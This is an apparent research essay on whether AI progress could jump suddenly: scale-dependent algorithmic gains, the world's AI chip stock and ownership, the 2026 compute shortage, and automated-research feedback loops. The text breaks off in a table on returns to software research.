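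Reasoning models went from their first public sign to wide use in four to six months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that set a new overall record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Outsiders had much less information in the months before September 2024, when OpenAI was developing the method privately.

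Reasoning models fall well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, which is ten years' progress. If methods had been improving 3- to 10-fold a year, a 10-fold gain equaled one or two years of progress, and a 100-fold gain, the top of Epoch's range, would equal about four at most. The effect on overall capability was smaller still, because compute was growing at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the existing trend from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

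The faster pace seen after April 2024 has continued at the same rate, about 15 points a year on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, with no sign of another jump between the two.

Reasoning training still resembles a small algorithmic overhang. It produced a large gain on chips companies already had, and several of them adopted it within months. But the gain could not have been available for very long before that. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Millidge's explanation is that a model learns from this training only if it sometimes gets the right answer by itself, and earlier models rarely did.

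## Do the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale?

Reasoning training greatly improved large models but would probably have done nothing for a model the size of GPT-2. A sudden jump requires a method that works at the scale of the chips companies already own, so it matters whether other big gains also depend on scale. If a method's gain grows with training compute, a small experiment will understate the benefit it would have on a large cluster, and a lab without a large cluster will never get most of that benefit.

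### The gain as a function of compute

So far, a compute-equivalent gain has been a single number, such as 3. The MIT FutureTech study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which traces most past progress to scale-dependent gains, replaces that number with a function, f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C FLOP. If f(C) is 3 at every C, the gain doesn't depend on scale.

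Loss falls with compute roughly as a power law, down towards a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Suppose the old method's loss above that floor is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β). For the two to match, the new method's smaller budget C/f must satisfy

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is fixed. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing as compute grows, and even a small difference between the exponents can have a large effect. With α = 0.10, ten times more compute removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, and with β = 0.125 it removes a quarter. The exponent on C is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so using 100,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger with no change to the method. A method that cut compute by a factor of 3 in an experiment at 10^20 FLOP would cut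 it by a factor of 30 at 10^25. One that needed twice as much compute as the old method at 10^18 FLOP would cut compute by a factor of 20 at 10^26.

This f(C) measures how much compute the new method saves. A lab that switches methods but still uses all its compute gains more than this, because the new method's curve is steeper. With C FLOP, it can train a model that the old method would need (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α) FLOP to match. The ratio of effective to actual compute therefore grows as C^(β/α − 1). In the example, 100,000 times more compute makes this ratio about 18 times larger.

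Gains can also shrink with scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Most estimates of yearly software progress leave out the possibility that gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues got their 6-fold figure from a statistical model that attributes all progress to better algorithms and data. They point out that progress might instead have raised the return on compute, which would make the gain depend on scale, but they left testing this for future work.

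### An old design against a new one

Before 2017, the leading network design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds, along with a Transformer with four later improvements removed, to find where the gains of the past decade came from.

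The researchers started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain in compute efficiency. A newer way of marking each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, gave a 1.87-fold gain. Different schedules for shrinking the training adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

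Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the researchers measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold. For the four later improvements alone, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. The swap would then exaggerate how much the modern engine had contributed. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported for unused ideas will overestimate an algorithmic overhang.

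Including other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the 7.9-fold gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate of 3-fold progress a year implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The researchers tested whether the efficiency gains depended on scale. They trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, over three days on eight V100s, a chip several years old. They then fitted a power law to the amount by which the loss exceeded an assumed minimum of 1.9.

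| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the exponent in f(C) is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. For the two Transformers, the exponent is only 0.04. Six years of improvements to the Transformer gave a small gain that was nearly the same at every scale.

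The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most extra compute into a larger model, so that as compute C grew, the number of parameters would grow as C^0.73 and the amount of training data D only as C^0.27. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss due to limited data is B/D^0.28, so it falls only as C^(−0.076) under Kaplan's rule, while the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154) under the corrected rule. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived gives a gain from switching rules of only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and over 100-fold at 10^26 FLOP.

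Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. Switching from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule accounts for a 352-fold gain in effective compute, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted for 2.6-fold. Together these make about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes explain 88% of it, and the LSTM-to-Transformer switch alone explains 72%. (An earlier version of the study went up to about 10^23 FLOP and arrived at more than 20,000-fold, a figure that other writers still quote.)

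This is a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. When the researchers held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it on a logarithmic scale. The exponents might be further off than that. AI researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so the comparison may favor Transformers. Epoch AI adds that the researchers had little compute to work with, and that gains may depend on scale differently at larger scales.

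If the result is roughly right, much of what looks like a stream of discoveries has been a few old discoveries becoming more valuable as compute grows. In one of the study's examples, a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with increasing compute, with no new inventions along the way. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, but it doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the researchers assumed a fixed 2-fold advantage over those. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might come to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law (chips doubling in power every two years) would give in a decade.

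Better data is the rival explanation for the missing efficiency gains, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter. He notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### Ideas that are cheap to find and expensive to use

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at large scale but helps little or even hurts at small scale. From published results, the paper estimates gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which computes attention from each token to only some of the earlier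 ones. It classes all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations it covers had gains of less than 2-fold each, or at most a 2- to 4-fold increase in running speed.

They also tested some of the innovations by training two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
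|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The penalty from the compute-dependent innovations disappeared as the model grew, but neither innovation became useful. The combined gain from the compute-independent innovations fell by nearly half when the model doubled in size, a larger change than their label suggests. Two tiny model sizes can't establish a trend in either direction, and the case for large compute-dependent gains still rests mainly on the published results, some of which are rough. For example, the 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing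 the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

Peter Barnett of MIRI seems to have found the opposite. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, and about half with only the total compute that trained GPT-2.

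The Transformer is one of the innovations that took little compute to develop. Training all the models in its paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight P100 chips. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours at full speed. The Chinchilla study used about 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s five months. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, but several of these still required a lot of hardware. Testing one of them, a technique for splitting a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

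Barnett measured the compute that people used to find an idea and show that it worked, while Sanderson and colleagues asked at what scale an idea improves efficiency. They say that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent innovation in small experiments. For example, the Transformer's inventors found it with less computing power than one modern chip provides, but its advantage became equivalent to giving its predecessor hundreds of times more compute only when companies trained much larger models.

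Counting innovations also gives them all equal weight. By Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the Transformer matters more than all the others combined, so a limit on compute that allows half of the innovations could allow much more or much less than half of the progress. Researchers with eight chips could have found the Transformer, but they could hardly have found the second-largest gain, the Chinchilla correction, because at their scale there was almost nothing to correct.

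Barnett's figures are also lower than the compute the discoveries took, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at full scale. But people with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute used in the published experiments has risen about 2.5-fold a year, not counting innovations that used almost none. If that continued, the median compute would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would reach about 1,000 H100s.

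Henry Josephson, who worked on the Chicago study, discusses a related disagreement in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Tom Davidson, who studies the speed of AI takeoff, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and points out that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. Experiments of that size are probably enough for a lab to tell that a compute-dependent idea is worth pursuing. If so, large companies can find such ideas without doing a full training run for each one, while universities and small companies may overlook them.

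### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed 2-fold efficiency gain for mixture-of-experts designs, based on earlier comparisons, because such designs are hard to test in tiny models. Several studies designed to measure this gain found that it is larger and grows with compute.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They held the computation per token fixed, varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, and compared the results with ordinary dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The smaller the share of experts in use,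 the better the model did for the same compute, and its advantage over dense models grew with training compute.

From these runs they predicted a more than 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, then tested this by training two models on the same trillion tokens. A model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, which is over thirty times the largest budget in their main experiments. But it is only one comparison, and it doesn't test how much the gain grows between that scale and today's largest runs.

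An older study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), estimates even larger gains, 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold above 10^25. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of three or more. Both also disagree with earlier work, which found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts narrows with scale and that dense models eventually do better. Krajewski and colleagues attribute that finding to researchers keeping the amount of training data fixed as models grew and making every expert as large as the layer it replaced.

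The direction of the effect depended on the experimental set-up. The growth in Krajewski and colleagues' results is modest, since a doubling over five orders of magnitude is an exponent of only 0.06. The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also allows for cases where adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent, which would keep the gain nearly fixed.

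Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests, based on the first two studies, that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. Even if the gain were only 2-fold, counting it as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share of their total from 88% to about 97%.

The evidence on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, is much weaker, and nobody has measured f(C) for it. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, partly because small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI also points to a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after choices about data and pre-training that also affect the result. Its main benefit may also be better performance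 on tasks unlike those in training, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

Gains from better data may instead shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, reports that filtering the training text helps at low compute but helps less as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all. If that holds, frontier models would be unlikely to get the 12-fold gain from better data that researchers measured in tiny models. It would also mean that the two explanations for past progress, data and scale, apply at different levels of compute.

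### Slower progress, or later and larger gains?

Forethought draws two opposite conclusions about what researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing.

If training runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress would be slower than most people believe. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimates that if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the Transformer. This is some evidence against an algorithmic overhang. Thousands of researchers have worked on the Transformer since 2017, yet the four later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave only a 1.33-fold gain at a fixed small scale. If today's methods could be improved in many easily found ways on existing chips, researchers might have found more of them by now. This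 is weaker evidence against an entirely different kind of method, such as the one Byrnes expects, because nobody was testing one.

The other conclusion is that past progress is a poor guide, since each increase in compute may open up a new set of possible improvements. On this view, some algorithms that nobody could have recognised as useful at 10^22 FLOP become obvious at 10^27, and researchers with large clusters start finding them. We can infer little about the size of this new set from the size of the earlier one. An algorithm would also give a larger gain if it were discovered later, so one that would give a 3-fold gain today might give 100-fold when applied with far more compute.

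How much later the discovery would have to come depends on the scaling exponents. With the exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, raising the gain from 3-fold to 100-fold takes about 280,000 times more compute if we count the gain as a saving, and about 8,000 times more if a lab spends its whole budget on the new method. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the discovery would have to come roughly six to nine years later. A one-year delay makes the gain only 1.5 to 1.7 times larger. Delay alone would turn a modest improvement into a dramatic one only slowly, unless the new method outscaled its predecessor by a wider margin than the Transformer did.

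As compute grows, researchers need less skill to recognise a method that scales well. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so almost any attempt would reveal its advantage. This makes such a method less likely to stay hidden for many years while many people are experimenting on large clusters, though it doesn't help if nobody tries the idea.

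Only one of the two best-documented gains was visible at small scale. The Transformer's advantage was already nearly 8-fold at around 10^16 FLOP in Gundlach and colleagues' runs. The gain from the Chinchilla correction was practically invisible at 10^20 FLOP, and researchers found it only when they used a thousand times more compute. By the study's formula, it was about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP, and developers could apply it in their next training runs without new hardware. This is a small example of an efficiency gain that built up unnoticed as compute grew, hidden by a method that researchers thought they understood.

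Scale-dependence also affects how far automated researchers could get on a fixed stock of chips, because they couldn't rely on growing compute to make old discoveries more valuable. Ho thinks they might find methods that scale unusually well but look unimpressive in small tests, or accumulate many small gains that work at any scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, or people would have done them already. Gains from better data may depend less on compute.

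One practical reason to expect some warning is that a lab can learn that a new method's gain will grow without running it at full scale. It can train small models at several sizes and compare the slopes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer in three days on eight old chips. However, they already knew the answer and used a design that others had spent years tuning. A lab that got the same slopes from an unfamiliar method would have good reason to try it on a larger cluster, but it couldn't tell from those runs alone whether to expect a gain of 500-fold or 35,000-fold.

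## How much compute could be turned quickly to a new method?

If small runs suggested that a new method gave a large gain, a lab would want to try it on as many chips as it could get. The number of chips would partly determine how far capability rose in the first few months. The world has an enormous number of AI chips, but any one developer uses only a fraction of them, and most are already in use.

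### The world's AI chips

Companies buy many kinds of AI chip, so researchers add them up in "H100-equivalents". This unit compares how many low-precision (8-bit) operations a chip can do per second with what an Nvidia H100 can do. One of Google's newest TPU chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

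Sales grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, doubling every 7 months, according to Epoch AI's trend fitted to quarterly figures. Growth has slowed since a surge of roughly 6-fold in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 9 months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total capacity rose 2.6-fold in the latest year. By a rough calculation, that rate would take the total from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2025 to about 40 million a year later.

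Some published growth figures are much higher. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and that it doubles every 7 months. These figures can't both be right, because doubling every 7 months from January 2022 to May 2026 gives about 170-fold growth. Growing 1,000-fold at that rate would take nearly six years.

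The larger figure probably comes from a running total that starts too low. Epoch AI's sales table begins in the first quarter of 2022 with about 47,000 H100-equivalents and leaves out every chip sold earlier. By the end of 2025 the total was 20 million, about 430 times as many, and the ratio kept rising in 2026. But Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had been growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a quarter's sales are about a fifth of the stock, so the true total in early 2022 was nearer 250,000. The stock then grew about 80-fold by the end of 2025, which is close to what a 7-month doubling time would give.

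H100-equivalents measure arithmetic capacity but not memory. In one year, the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips rose 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold. Totals in H100-equivalents would therefore misstate how much hardware is usable for a learning method that spent most of its time moving data.

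### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

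OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta own millions of chips but use many of them to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents out others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

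| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

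A developer that found a far better method at that time could have applied it to at most about a tenth of the world's running chips, unless it rented more or the method spread.

This share may rise. OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies that together held 20% of the stock kept growing at those relative rates, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A company that discovered a new method could then control several times the share that any developer has now. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies would have to grow more slowly from around that point, because they could no longer grow by taking chips from everyone else.

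### Half the chips for a month

A developer uses its chips to run experiments that test ideas and smaller models, to train the final model it will release, and to serve customers (inference). In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, which here includes all training. In 2024 research got more than half, and most of that went to experiments, not final training runs. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. The final training run of a company's best model therefore uses a fairly small share of its compute.

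Suppose a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents moved half of them, 870,000, to one training run for a month. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a month has 2.6 million seconds. At 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, an assumption Epoch AI has used for large runs, the month would yield

870,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

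The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5 used about a fifth of that. In one month, the company could do a run about seven times as large as GPT-5's, or 1.4 times as large as Grok 4's. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 5-fold a year, so a sevenfold increase equals a little over a year of ordinary growth. If the new method also had a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the company's effective compute would be 70 times GPT-5's. Measured in orders of magnitude, nearly half of that increase would come from moving the chips.

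The example is generous because it compares the new run with a model that used little of its developer's compute. A company that normally gives a sixth of its chips to a final run for three months already uses as much compute as half its chips provide in one month. Redirecting half its chips would finish the run two months sooner but wouldn't make it any larger.

Switching compute to a new method also faces physical obstacles. Anthropic's main campus in Indiana, one of the largest AI sites in the world, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run needing 870,000 would not have fit there, so the company would have had to split it between distant sites. Site size is becoming less of a limit. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic also rents different kinds of chips, including Amazon's Trainium,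 Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and engineers would need to adapt new training code to each.

### Idle chips and chips that can change jobs

The amount of idle compute is a poor guide to how much a company could redirect to a new method. At the end of 2025, buyers had paid for about 4 million H100-equivalents that they probably hadn't installed yet, so nobody could have trained a model on them that month. OpenAI's research chips were busy, but OpenAI could have stopped most of the experiments on them in an afternoon.

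OpenAI might be able to move half its chips to a new method by suspending nearly all its other research, without cutting off any customers. Moving more than half would be harder, because OpenAI would have to turn away paying users and perhaps break contracts. A cloud company has less freedom to move its chips, because it has already promised most of them to others.

Buying more chips takes longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far ahead a developer has to plan for compute at different scales:

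| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
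| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These times can be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But for a company that already uses more than a million chips, any large addition would probably arrive too late to affect the first few months after a discovery.

Supply responded much faster after ChatGPT came out in 2022, which Newman attributes to a different kind of overhang. Chip factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips without anyone building a new industry. Newman thinks that reserve is running out. By 2030 AI may take most of the world's advanced chip production, leaving little other production to convert.

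### The shortage of 2026

By spring 2026 demand for AI chips had outgrown supply. Newman reports that the price of renting an H100, which had been falling as the chip aged, had begun to rise sharply, and Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% that year. AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightened their usage limits or began charging by use. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Memory was scarce too. One analyst Newman cites expected AI to take more than half the world's production of ordinary computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and laptop and phone prices were already rising.

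Much of the demand came from AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), researchers estimated that the number of tokens people want was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. They also calculated what Nvidia's newest generation of chips, some 40% of the total, could produce if they all ran one large open model:

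| Length of each request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

AI providers worldwide were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both what users sent and what models wrote. The chips could have handled that if requests were short or of medium length, but not if they were very long, as agents' requests typically are. These estimates are highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. But the calculation suggests that the shortage came more from what people were asking models to do than from how many people were asking.

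Shares in AI companies and chipmakers fell sharply in October and November 2026, but the shortage of AI chips seems to have continued. On 18 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said that demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply. It also reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped had doubled from the second quarter to the third. Those figures are from before share prices fell, so the evidence for a continuing shortage is mainly one line in an overview. Chip rental prices from December would be a better test.

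A fall in share prices can slow the building of new data centres, though it doesn't remove the compute already installed. In May, Epoch AI noted that capital spending was consuming most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. The more these companies depend on outside money, the more investors' doubts could slow the growth of available compute.

### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for chips

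In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. V3 had matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Many investors concluded that better methods would make chips less valuable, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied by invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. An essay from Epoch AI, published in the weeks after the fall, agrees that spending on compute would rise but rejects the paradox as a reason. In today's energy markets, for example, greater efficiency usually reduces total use. What matters is how readily people replace other things with AI when AI gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard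 model,

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

If AI becomes ten times cheaper, spending on it relative to everything else rises about 3-fold when σ is 1.5 and falls by about two thirds when σ is 0.5.

The essay gives two reasons to expect AI to be on the first side of that line. Better methods produce a better model from each large training run, which makes large runs a better investment. They also let customers afford more and better AI, which can replace other inputs, especially human labour. The first reason applies only to methods that still help at the largest scale. The essay says most of DeepSeek's methods do, unlike distillation.

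Spending after January 2025 fits the essay's prediction. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter and four times as much as when GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure.

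This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending. Investors might have spent as much or more on less efficient methods because they expected AI to be valuable anyway. R1 also didn't test the effect of a sudden, very large gain, since DeepSeek's improvement was in line with the existing trend, according to the essay.

The essay also describes how the pattern could end. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, while the cost of computing fell enormously. After the dot-com crash, spending fell as a share of GDP, although computers kept getting cheaper. Most people who want a mobile phone have one, and a second adds little. If AI stopped gaining new abilities and nearly everyone already had a good chatbot, a method that halved the compute needed would mostly save compute. Companies would then have spare chips available for a later breakthrough.

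### How busy chips could feed a jump

Growing demand for chips supports Christiano's argument from profit, at least for gains of the size companies have found so far. When companies find a better method, they order more chips and keep them in use, so there is no large stock of unused chips when the next method arrives.

But companies assign chips to whatever work is most valuable, and a much better method could change what that is. Suppose the method cut training compute tenfold and the compute needed to run an equally good model about threefold, as in the earlier example where the saving divides evenly between parameters and data. A company that used half its chips for customers could then serve the same requests with about a third of those chips, which would free about a third of its total. Customers would find new uses for the cheaper service, but that might take months, and the company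 could start a training run on the freed chips in the meantime.

The company might also decide that a training run was worth more than its customers' business. Developers already limit what customers can use when chips are scarce, and could limit it further. If training took only ten or so H100s, as Byrnes expects, the company wouldn't need to take chips from customers for training, but would want them for running copies of the trained model. Byrnes guesses that each copy would need one gaming GPU, in which case half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run almost 9 million copies at human speed.

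Chips can also move between companies. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or less than $6 an hour for each H100-equivalent, for its part of the Colossus data centres because the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner. At $6 an hour, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $4.3 billion a month, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A leading developer with a dramatic discovery could afford that, but it would have more trouble finding unreserved chips. Its bids would also push up the price, and a rival that guessed the reason would want to keep its own chips.

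## Could automated research compress years of efficiency gains into months?

A company that had automated its AI research could benefit from a better method without buying more chips. Its researchers would be programs running on the chips it already had, so more efficient software would let it run more of them the same day, and they could start looking for the next improvement. In this kind of software intelligence explosion, AI would both find the algorithmic overhang and use it up. Ordinary discoveries could produce such an explosion if they came faster and faster.

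Automated research may not compress years of efficiency gains into months. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Eth and Davidson (2025) give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it takes them three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes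 a month and a half, the third takes little more than a month, and all later doublings fit within eight months of the start.

More generally, let S be the efficiency of the software and R all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Then

S = R^r

Here r is the returns to software research, or the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If chips are fixed and AI does all the research, the number of researchers is proportional to S, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

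dR/dt = c × S

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are there to supply it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a month.

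| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
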